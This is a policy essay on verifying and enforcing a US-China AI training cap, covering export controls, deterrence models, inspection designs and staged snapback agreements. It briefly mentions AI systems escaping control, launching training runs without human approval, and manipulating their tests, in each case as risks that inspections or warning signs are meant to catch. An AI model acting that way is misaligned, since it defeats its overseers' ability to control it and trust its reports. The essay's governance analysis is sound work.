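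An AI violation would be especially hard to demonstrate. A photograph of cooling towers would prove that a data centre exists, but not that it was used to train a forbidden model. Stolen logs might prove it to an expert, but Beijing could call them forgeries and say that the chips had been used to serve customers. The model's economic or military effects might eventually reveal the violation, but by then, as Baker and colleagues note, the model might already have caused harm or given its owner an unfair advantage.

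Secret intelligence has convinced other countries most easily when neutral inspectors could check it. In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Their intelligence services had been watching the site for years. Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency about the plant a few days earlier, apparently because it knew the plant had been discovered, and the agency's inspectors were inside by the end of October. Under an AI agreement that gave nobody the right to visit a suspect site, other governments would have to decide whether to believe what the United States said it had seen.

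## Would a detected violation cost the violator enough to deter it?

The United States and China could each do serious economic harm to the other in response to a detected violation. The United States and its allies control most of the world's advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and China controls minerals that American factories need. But a threat deters only if the violator expects the other government to carry it out, and both governments have been using this leverage to bargain over trade. A Chinese violator would also start out behind the United States in AI, so a secret training run would gain it less in the first months than critics tend to assume.

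### After detection

In *After Detection—What?* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961), Fred Iklé complained that governments were putting great effort into detecting violations and very little into deciding what to do about them. He argued that a government tempted to cheat would weigh the likely reaction as well as the risk of exposure. It might expect foreign criticism to fade and its rival to have trouble agreeing on a response and paying for it.

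The earlier model of cheating assumed that a violator who was caught always lost its gain, G, and paid a penalty, S. Suppose instead that the injured government responds only with probability r, and that the violator otherwise keeps what it gained. With p as the chance of detection, cheating is a bad bet only if

p × r > G/(G + S)

With a prize of 10 and a penalty of 30, the government must detect and respond to at least a quarter of violations to deter them. If it responds to only half the violations it detects, it has to detect half of all violations instead of a quarter. If it responds to fewer than a quarter of those it detects, even perfect detection will not deter anyone.

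A democracy may hesitate for reasons other than the embarrassment that Dodge describes. The evidence may be an intercepted message that the president cannot publish. Diplomats may hope to save the agreement in private, as Washington did for years over Russia's banned missile. Voters may not want to hear about a violation. In November 1936 Stanley Baldwin, Britain's prime minister, told Parliament that if he had called an election a few years earlier and said that Germany was rearming and Britain must too, nothing would have made his defeat more certain.

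Commercial interests can also delay a response, as in the recent American enforcement of the chip controls. US authorities spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had diverted Nvidia chips to China, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. They put it on a trade blacklist only in late November 2026. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* says the Trump administration had resisted tougher export rules to keep the AI boom going and improve relations with Beijing. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that, according to a Democratic member, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to two House committees on 1 December that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of the rules, which he had previously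 denied.

Press coverage eventually sped up the government's response. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. He says he did not believe she was a spy, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. The Commerce Department issued new chip controls four days after he resigned. Openness, which critics blame for slowing democracies down, can also make it politically harder for them to do nothing.

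### What each side can withhold

| Form of leverage | Who could use it | How soon it hurts | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop selling AI chips | United States and allies | Years | Lost sales; China builds substitutes sooner |
| Stop selling or servicing chipmaking machines | United States, Netherlands, Japan | Months to years | Lost sales; quarrels between allies |
| Cut off rented computing power | United States | Days | Lost business for data centres in friendly countries |
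| Restrict mineral exports | China | Weeks to months | Customers find other suppliers |
| Resume AI development | Either side | Months | The slowdown ends |
| Sabotage the project | Either side | Hours to months | Retaliation, possibly war |

American power over chips starts with the machines used to make them. Five companies make most of the advanced equipment: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States. McGuire said on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, that nobody can make advanced chips without some American technology. The US government therefore claims authority over such chips even when a foreign company designs and makes them. The Trump administration first used this authority in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories, and the Biden administration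 extended it to all of China.

Biden's staff spent two years preparing the controls, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), knowing that they would have to force allies to comply and that the controls might hurt Nvidia's sales. McGuire estimated that a ban on chip sales would take a few years to hurt China, because it would still have every chip it had already bought. Withdrawing the engineers and spare parts that keep chipmaking machines running would hurt sooner, but it would not affect chips already in data centres.

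### Who is selling chips to China?

The US government has reversed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, and in July it relented. Nvidia and its rival AMD then agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2025). In December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, which was about 30 per cent more powerful than the best Chinese chip at the time, according to *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025).

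Between that December and May 2026, the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chips to Chinese companies, according to licensing data released by a House committee. Most did not arrive quickly, partly because Beijing also limited imports. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August, under Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company was thought to be allowed up to 100,000 chips, and that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

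Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*, which cites Reuters. At perhaps $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, enough for two training runs at the 10²⁶ cap. In mid-November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the decision was final.

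American law therefore allows some chip sales to China, but Beijing restricts them and Nvidia has halted its own. The threat of a ban is weaker than it looks because Beijing was already turning chips away. Huang told Congress in December that a complete ban would push China to develop its own industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He has long argued that sales would make China dependent on American technology. Dependence would create leverage, but Nvidia stands to profit from the argument, and China has kept investing heavily in its own chips while buying American ones. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues instead that sales would boost China's chip industry. He has an interest too, because his company competes with Chinese developers.

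### Rented chips

An export ban doesn't take away chips a company has already bought, but a company that rents chips in another country can lose access to them the same day. McGuire mentioned this as a possible advantage of letting Chinese companies use American cloud services, although the supplier would have to know which customers were really Chinese.

The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 restricts this kind of rental. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre with controlled chips generally needs American permission to give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. The training run at the cap would need more than fifty times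 as many.

Overseas data centres supply roughly 30 per cent of Chinese companies' AI computing power, according to an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. The rule had an effect within days. Tencent's president said it "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba said it might scale back its data centre plans. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance.

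But China had not broken an AI agreement, because none existed. The threat of losing rented computing can deter a violation only if China keeps access when it complies. Washington could restore some of that deterrent by granting licences under a future agreement and cancelling them if it found a violation.

### China's minerals

China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It also dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside cars, missiles and hard drives. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them. Ford closed its Chicago car plant for a week that May because it could not get magnets.

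Trump soon backed down in the trade war, and both *The Straits Times* and GZERO Media give Chinese retaliation much of the credit. He and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea that October. China then suspended some of its restrictions, including a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. On 24 November 2026 it extended that suspension, but only until 27 January. Exporters still need licences and may not sell to the American military, according to Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*.

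Restricting mineral exports hurts China as well. After China withheld rare earths from Japan in 2010, Japan paid for mining in Australia and cut China's share of its supply from about 90 per cent to about 60. Beijing also values its truce with Trump. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that China needed to stop the escalation of export controls and hold off on reimposing its own.

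China's leverage would give Beijing a way to punish an American violation of an AI agreement, which matters because China could do so little in an American court. But Beijing could also use that leverage to retaliate if Washington punished a Chinese violation.

### How far behind is China?

The injured country could also resume the AI development it had given up. It would not need an ally's permission or proof that satisfied other governments. But it would lose the slowdown it signed the agreement to get, and the threat would deter Beijing only if American companies could quickly pull ahead.

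A late-2026 article in the newsletter *ChinaTalk* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States in AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. The first estimate comes from Epoch AI, which compared the release dates of models with similar abilities and found an average gap of about seven months. The article estimates that the real gap is about two months longer, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for a while.

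The second number is based on computing power. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how much models have improved with more computing power, it calculated that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that Chinese laboratories recover about half of that lead, or 6.5 months, through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. Its evidence, which includes experiments by DeepSeek, is limited.

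*ChinaTalk* compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves effort by riding behind the leader. They also save money by buying training materials months later for much less, and by adopting methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. American companies are trying to make following harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects distillers to find ways around them.

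The estimate also gives a rough idea of how much each measure could change the American lead. Sixteen is two doubled three times, so each doubling of the American advantage in computing adds about 3.25 months. If Chinese laboratories lost the 30 per cent of their computing power that they rent abroad, the ratio would rise from 16 to about 23, which is half a doubling and would add less than two months. Similarly, if American laboratories gave up half their computing power, their lead would shrink by only about three months.

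A Chinese laboratory that secretly broke a cap while American companies kept to it would first have to catch up. It could still copy the models that American companies had already released, and might catch up in six or seven months. Without copying, it might take 13 or 14. Once it caught up, it would have no one ahead of it to copy. In the earlier example of a breakout, the honest side needed nine months from the start of the violation to train a matching model. That would be fast enough if the violator took 13 or 14 months to catch up, but slightly too slow if it took six or seven.

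This makes an early violation less attractive to China than the critics suggest, but the protection would not last. If both countries kept to the cap for two years, Chinese companies would reach it too, and a Chinese violator would no longer start behind. Stealing an American model could close the gap immediately, and past rates of progress might be a poor guide if AI systems did much of the research themselves. The estimate also gives Beijing a reason to worry, because an American company that broke the cap would start with the better model and far more chips.

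*ChinaTalk* concludes that restricting American laboratories' computing power or methods would erase a chunk of the United States' lead but probably not all of it, so the country might be able to regulate AI without an agreement. If that is right, complying alone would harm the United States less than the critics fear, at least while China remains short of chips.

### Throttling in exchange for pacing

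The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, proposed using American leverage to get an agreement in the first place. They argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's AI development, and to give up throttling in exchange for Chinese pacing.

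The obvious way for the United States to put pressure on China is to restrict its access to chips and rented computing. China would then have to choose between continuing a race it was losing and accepting a slowdown that applied to both countries. If China signed an agreement and then cheated, the United States could reimpose the restrictions, perhaps through a clause that restored them automatically.

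If Washington gave China a million chips up front in exchange for signing, it could not take them back after a violation. Access to rented computing power would be a safer reward, since Washington could withdraw it.

Dodge and Hochberg want to deny China the technology whatever it promises. That would slow China down, but it would leave Washington with little to threaten after a violation, because China would already be denied the technology while it complied.

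Beijing might also refuse to bargain under a threat. A state newspaper had already called Amodei's proposal a trick to preserve American dominance, and an explicit threat to hold China back would seem to confirm that charge. If Goldstein and Salib are right that China will not accept second place forever, the agreement has to let China catch up in some way. The American lead would then shrink as the agreement succeeded, and the threat would weaken with it.

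### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a harsher form of deterrence. They argue that a major power would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could produce a system capable of dominating that power. Because each side knows this, neither should try to build one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

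A state would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, for example through an employee or malicious code. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

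Successful sabotage would punish the violator and take away its gain. But the saboteur has to know where the project is and when it becomes dangerous. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this an "observability problem", in which a state could miss a real threat or attack a harmless project it had misread. A forbidden run inside a declared data centre would be especially hard to single out. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja have replied to critics that deterrence can work without a precise red line.

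Sabotage may also only delay a violator. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them within months. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a larger and more secret nuclear programme. An AI developer could recover even faster if it had saved copies of its partly trained model at another site.

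The most serious objection to sabotage is that it could escalate. Hendrycks and his co-authors would have a state strike first, in peacetime, at a building on a nuclear-armed rival's territory, whereas mutual assured destruction threatens a response to a nuclear attack. The rival could not be sure that the attack would stop there, and might hit back at American data centres or the power grid. A state that expected sabotage would also have reason to hide its work, spread it over many sites or finish it quickly, all of which would make an agreement harder to verify. Chinese leaders know that an American president would probably find it easier to cancel a cloud licence than to order such an attack.

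### Will the leverage last?

China's chip industry is still small. The Institute for Progress expected it to make only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026, according to Noahpinion's *America's chip export controls are working*. Huawei does not expect to match Nvidia's H200, released in 2024, until late 2027.

Reports conflict on whether Chinese companies still depend on American chips. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, in The American Conservative, says that a Chinese model released in June may rival Anthropic's Mythos at cybersecurity, and that its developer reportedly trained it on Chinese chips. But according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's banned Blackwell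 chips. If DePue is right, Chinese companies still need American chips, and American controls do a poor job of stopping them from using those chips. There is little public evidence for either claim.

Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the American and allied hold on chips and similar technology has a half-life of five to ten years, and think even that would require much stricter enforcement. With a half-life of five years, a penalty worth 30 today would be worth about 20 in three years. In the model, with a prize of 10 and a guaranteed response, the United States would then need to catch a third of violations instead of a quarter to deter them. Using the leverage can also weaken it faster. Analysts told *The Straits Times* that the November rule was turning home-grown chips from a back-up plan into a priority for Chinese companies.

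The United States has also used some of this leverage for other purposes. Under the October 2025 truce, it suspended a rule that blocked exports to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and China paused its newest controls on rare earths. Phillips-Robins wrote that Trump seemed to have won nothing from China when he announced the H200 sales, and suggested releasing the chips slowly and using each shipment as leverage. Bessent has kept chip controls out of the AI talks. That protects the talks from trade disputes, but it also leaves Beijing no reason to expect to lose chips if it breaks a promise about AI.

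China can retaliate even when American pressure is lawful. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule, which it said violated understandings between Trump and Xi. If Washington cut off computing power to punish a proven violation, Beijing could stop mineral exports the same week, and a president facing idle car plants might give way, as Trump did in 2025. The United States could reduce that risk by stockpiling gallium and magnets and paying for mines and refineries elsewhere, but it would have to do so years in advance.

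## Can an agreement work without good faith?

Two governments that expect each other to cheat can still make an agreement work if each can check what the other is doing and stop complying before it has lost much. Several designs for AI agreements try to meet these conditions. Those that could start soonest would reveal a great deal to a rival's inspectors, while those that protect secrets rely on devices still in development. Dividing an agreement into short, reversible steps would limit the harm from a violation under any of these designs, but it would achieve nothing if China refused all checks.

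### How much must a state reveal?

A government can prove that it is complying with an arms agreement by letting the other side inspect, so fear of cheating does not fully explain why rivals so seldom limit their weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is that inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see things that would help their own country in a war or an arms race. Monitoring must therefore make detection likely enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

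Suppose China would keep to a cap on training if American inspectors had at least a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation. Counting chips would give them a 40 per cent chance and reveal almost nothing else. Reading training logs would raise the chance to 70 per cent but reveal how Chinese models work. Access to military data centres would raise it to 90 per cent but reveal what the armed forces are planning. An agreement is possible if Beijing can tolerate inspectors reading the logs, but if it will tolerate only the counting of chips, no level of monitoring will satisfy both governments.

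The theory implies that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was cheating, rivals could always reach an agreement, however large the gain from cheating and however slow the response. Inspectors would spot a violation at once, and the honest side would then respond just as slowly as it would have without an agreement, so signing would not have left it worse off. This would answer much of the critics' worry about slow democracies. But the argument fits AI imperfectly, because a country that had paused its research for a year would start its response further behind than if it had never signed.

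Closed states have more to lose from inspections. Inspectors at a Chinese data centre might learn about corruption, weak military units or quarrels among officials, whereas newspapers have already printed most of what they would learn about the country at an American one. Beijing could therefore have reason to keep inspectors out even if it were complying with the agreement. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive United Nations inspections in the 1990s because Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use them to help overthrow him. The United States did reportedly use the inspectors' organisation for spying.

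Democracies have also resisted inspections. Britain opposed them between the world wars because they would have exposed its military weaknesses. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of missile sites, but then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to less intrusive inspections in the INF Treaty, partly because American engineers devised a factory-gate sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

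### Why AI is a hard case

How hard it is to make an agreement work without good faith depends partly on how easily an inspector can tell military equipment from civilian equipment. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By the 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and the superpowers could limit them without inspections.

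How widely armies and industries use the technology also matters, because inspectors of a common technology may learn about much besides what they came to check. Nuclear plants are hard to tell from weapons plants but stand apart from the rest of the economy, so most countries tolerate inspectors there. By the late 1970s, satellites were both hard to tell from weapons and widely used. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked the United States to count the Space Shuttle as a weapon. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

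AI is more like satellites than nuclear plants because the same chips and models can serve a hospital or a missile command, and the software is spreading through both economies and both armed forces. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether states can tell that others are complying. Governments could avoid much of the problem by regulating conduct, such as attacks on other countries' networks, but they would then learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

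A cap on training is easier to check than this comparison suggests. It would apply to every large run, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not need to tell military AI from civilian AI. Coe and Vaynman note that governments between the wars could similarly have made forbidden military vehicles easier to spot by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, at a huge cost to their economies. A cap on training would cost far less, because everyone could keep using existing models. But inspectors would still have to tell a forbidden training run from the ordinary running of models for customers, without copying the company's code.

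### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues' design does the most to protect secrets. It can support many rules, including a cap on training or a requirement to test a model before wide release, as long as the regulated activity uses thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that a company's chips did the work it declared, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no hidden data centre exists.

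Three of the six layers use technology. Security features inside the chips could record what they run. Devices on the cables between chips could intercept data and compare it with the company's declaration. Sensors such as power meters could estimate how much computing took place, and a small, physically secured set of chips could repeat parts of the declared work to check that the results match. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

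The sensors do not need to be perfect. If 40,000 chips ran for three months and inspectors could account for 90 per cent of the computing, the rest would amount to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is roughly an eighth of a 10²⁶ cap, so a company could not hide a forbidden run in it.

Refusing to cooperate would itself break the agreement, and the other states could presume that the refusing state was hiding something worse, as they do in nuclear inspections. This design mainly reduces the difference in visibility between democracies and China, because a meter in Shenzhen gives the same reading whether or not China has a free press. But the technical layers need years of work, and Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around them until engineers have made substantial progress. The whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin much sooner, but nobody knows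 how well they would work.

### Rival inspectors inside the laboratories

Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, would not wait for the devices. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), they propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would each work inside the other country's AI companies. The inspectors would question staff, examine the hardware and have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could see what a company's head of information security sees.

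This access would let governments enforce rules that they could not check with satellites or power meters. Inspectors could find out whether AI systems were starting training runs without human approval, how long agents worked unsupervised, and which skills a company was teaching a model in post-training, the stage after the main training run.

Choussat and Khoja point out that companies already collect most of this information for their own use, so they could open it to inspectors without new technology, though doing so would take an extraordinary political decision. They expect the political will to come from a shock that frightens both governments at once, such as mass unemployment or an AI system that escapes control. If one side refused inspection or later ended it, the other would have to fall back on export controls or sabotage.

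Whole-lab inspection would do more than the other designs to narrow the gap in visibility between the two sides' private companies, but it would do less about state projects. Choussat and Khoja write about frontier companies, not the NSA or the Chinese armed forces, where each side has most reason to suspect the other. Inspectors would therefore have to find state projects by looking for missing chips.

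### A ban with registered chips

MIRI, an institute that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted the most restrictive agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the example cap used so far. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an executive council, of which they would be the first members, and the ban might last for decades.

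The agreement would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-class chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, power use, intelligence and challenge inspections (visits to a suspect site at another party's request). At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small group of unmonitored chips would pose little danger at first.

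That margin would shrink as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After two years at that rate, the same 16 chips could train a model in under seven months that would once have taken them five years. The draft would therefore also prohibit research that advances frontier AI, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

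If a country stayed outside the ban or openly broke it, the coalition would begin with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the country's project. The draft narrows the gap in visibility between countries, and it could speed up the response a little by settling the possible penalties in advance. But with only two founding members on the council, each would be judging the other. Scher and colleagues also concede that keeping the chips would let a country break out quickly, whereas destroying them and the factories that make them could make that take a decade or more.

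The drafters also acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They accept these drawbacks, and a reader who thinks superintelligence has a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody may too, but one who thinks the risk is tiny will not.

### Agreed warning signs

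Shlomit Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets rules against money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs and on what developers must stop doing when one appears, rather than set a permanent limit on AI. The signs might include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models trying harder to manipulate their tests, or a sudden jump in the use of chips.

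For example, the two countries might agree that if AI systems design more than half of a laboratory's experiments, the laboratory will start no new training runs until outsiders have checked its safeguards. Agreeing on the consequence in advance would reduce the asymmetry of response, since leaders would not have to debate what to do during a crisis. The two governments could still disagree about whether the laboratory had reached the threshold, and the figures would come from inside the laboratory. Wagman acknowledges that evaluators within companies do not solve the problem of trust between governments.

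In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) looks to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) for a way to check compliance. She describes independent panels, with members from government and business, that would assess both companies and states. Those that met the standards would gain trust and access to markets, while the rest would face rising costs. She thinks an understanding between Washington and Beijing would not be enough, so a wide coalition such as the G20 would apply the pressure.

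The FATF assesses countries periodically and puts those that fall short on a "grey list" or a "black list", as the Responsible AI Institute's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* explains. Countries change their laws to get off these lists. NUP (2026), a publication from Neapolis University in Cyprus, reports that Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa left the grey list after completing their action plans on time.

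None of those four is a great power. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for failing to record who really owned American companies, but did not put it on the grey list. Congress passed a law to fix this in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 without adding it to the black list. Its penalties work well on countries that need access to foreign banks, and would probably work on a mid-sized country with an AI programme. The United States and China could resist them much more easily.

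### Small steps and snapback

The last design limits how much either side has at stake at any moment. The parties divide the agreement into steps, and neither takes its next step until it has verified the other's last one. A snapback clause automatically restores suspended penalties or freedoms once a violation is found, so a government has to act to prevent a response rather than to start one.

The Iran nuclear deal used both devices. The United States lifted its nuclear sanctions in January 2016, only after inspectors had confirmed that Iran had completed its main promised cuts. If a party later complained of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Since any permanent member could veto that vote, Iran's friends could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause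 in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. China, which had accepted the clause in 2015, joined Russia in calling the move invalid. Powerful countries can therefore ignore a snapback even when the agreement makes it automatic.

For AI, the two governments might agree to halt all training above 10²⁶ operations for up to two years, in these steps:

1. The United States gives China a list of its data centres above 10 megawatts, and China compares it with its own satellite pictures.
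2. China provides a similar list, and American analysts compare it with satellite pictures and chip sales.
3. If the Chinese list holds up, the United States licenses Chinese companies to rent a fixed amount of computing power abroad for three months.
4. China stops training above the cap, and lets inspectors count the chips and install power meters at sites that Washington picks from the list.
5. If the count matches the list, American companies stop training above the cap for three months, under the same inspections.
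6. Every three months, each side renews its pause only after its inspectors have confirmed the other's. The rental licences expire on the same dates.

If China gave a false list at step 2 and analysts noticed, the United States would have disclosed only a list of mostly public facts. If China turned inspectors away at step 4, the United States could cancel the rentals that day, although it could not take back models already trained on the rented chips. If China openly broke the pause or refused a check after step 5, American companies would have lost at most three months of training. *ChinaTalk* estimated the American lead at six to seven months, so the loss would be at most half of that lead.

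Secret cheating could set the United States back further. Suppose China cheats from the first day of the American pause, and each quarterly check has a 50 per cent chance of exposing it. The United States loses three months half the time, six months a quarter of the time, and so on. It loses about six months on average, with a less than 1 per cent chance of losing the full two years. If each check has only a 30 per cent chance, the average loss rises to just over nine months, and the chance of losing two years to 8 per cent. If the United States had agreed to a two-year pause with a single check at the end, it would have lost all 24 months in either case.

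These figures assume that each check is independent, but a violation that escapes one check may escape them all for the same reason. The three-month limit is firm only when China refuses a check or inspectors catch a violation. The loss also grows if American companies disband their teams, so the agreement should let them keep their chips and staff ready.

Frequent checks bring false alarms too. If each quarterly check has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly suggesting a violation, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is about 34 per cent. A sensible snapback would therefore delay the next renewal and give the accused side perhaps two weeks to open the suspect site, instead of ending the agreement.

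China would also be taking risks. The United States could leave after step 4, once it had learned what was inside the Chinese sites, so Beijing would probably want visits to start with commercial data centres. Iran learned how much the order of steps matters when Washington withdrew after Iran had made physical changes that were hard to reverse.

Dividing an agreement into small steps does not guarantee that the parties will complete it. In September 2005 North Korea agreed with the United States, China and three other governments to give up its nuclear programme on the principle of "action for action". It shut down its reactor and in June 2008 blew up the cooling tower, and the United States eased some penalties. The talks collapsed that December over how to verify what North Korea had declared. The United States had given up little, but North Korea still had its weapons, and it tested another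 bomb the following May.

Neither the United States nor China has much information to send through the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026, which would otherwise be a natural place to start. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that no American federal law requires companies to report safety incidents. The main federal office for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models.

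Each government could first require its own companies to report serious incidents quickly, and then share summaries. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, California, New York and China already have such reporting rules, with a deadline of about 72 hours in New York. The two countries could also develop monitoring devices together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies research on verification and shared protocols as suitable areas for rivals to work on together.

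MacCarthy and Schonander oppose trading concessions at this stage. They would discuss red lines and release restrictions only after regular exchanges of information had rebuilt some trust. Neither government would give up much by holding such talks, and they might well help. But they would show little about whether either government would keep a promise that required a sacrifice. An exchange of small, checked concessions would test that.

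| Design | What it restricts | Who checks | If a party refuses | Asymmetry it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers | Any rule on large-scale training or release | Jointly vetted devices, interviewers, informants, intelligence agencies | The refusal counts as a violation | Visibility |
| Whole-lab inspection | Automated research, post-training | American and Chinese inspectors inside companies | Export controls or sabotage | Visibility, mainly at companies |
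| MIRI's draft | Training above 10²⁴ operations, frontier research, unregistered chips | Coalition inspectors and national intelligence | Sanctions, then disruption | Visibility, and response a little |
| Warning signs | Specified work once a sign appears | Independent expert panels | Rising costs and lost market access | Response |
| Steps with snapback | Whatever the current step covers | Inspectors agreed for that step | The next step does not happen and licences lapse | Response |

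No treaty can give China independent courts, so under any of these designs democracies would still be more tightly bound at home than China. The designs make that difference matter less, because foreign inspectors can report violations that no Chinese judge would stop.

### Would inspections give away too much?

Chinese inspectors in American laboratories would see the methods that keep American companies ahead. Choussat and Khoja reply that inspections would change little because states can already steal these secrets by hacking and by bribing or pressuring staff. They are right that security is poor. But if China had already obtained everything useful through theft and copying, it would trail only because of its shortage of chips, and nobody has shown that. Inspectors would also learn more secrets than spies do, and learn them faster. Beijing would gain more from mutual inspections because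 its companies have more to learn.

A stolen training method is worth less during a pause, because nobody may use it for a large training run, but it becomes valuable if one side breaks the agreement. Negotiators could therefore begin with checks that reveal little, such as chip counts and power readings, and allow inspectors to read code only if a count or reading looked wrong.

A neutral organisation could do the inspecting and report only whether each side was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle remove the conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets, provided both governments trusted the organisation to be impartial and to keep out spies. Chinese officials remember that the United States used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy, and would want their own people involved.

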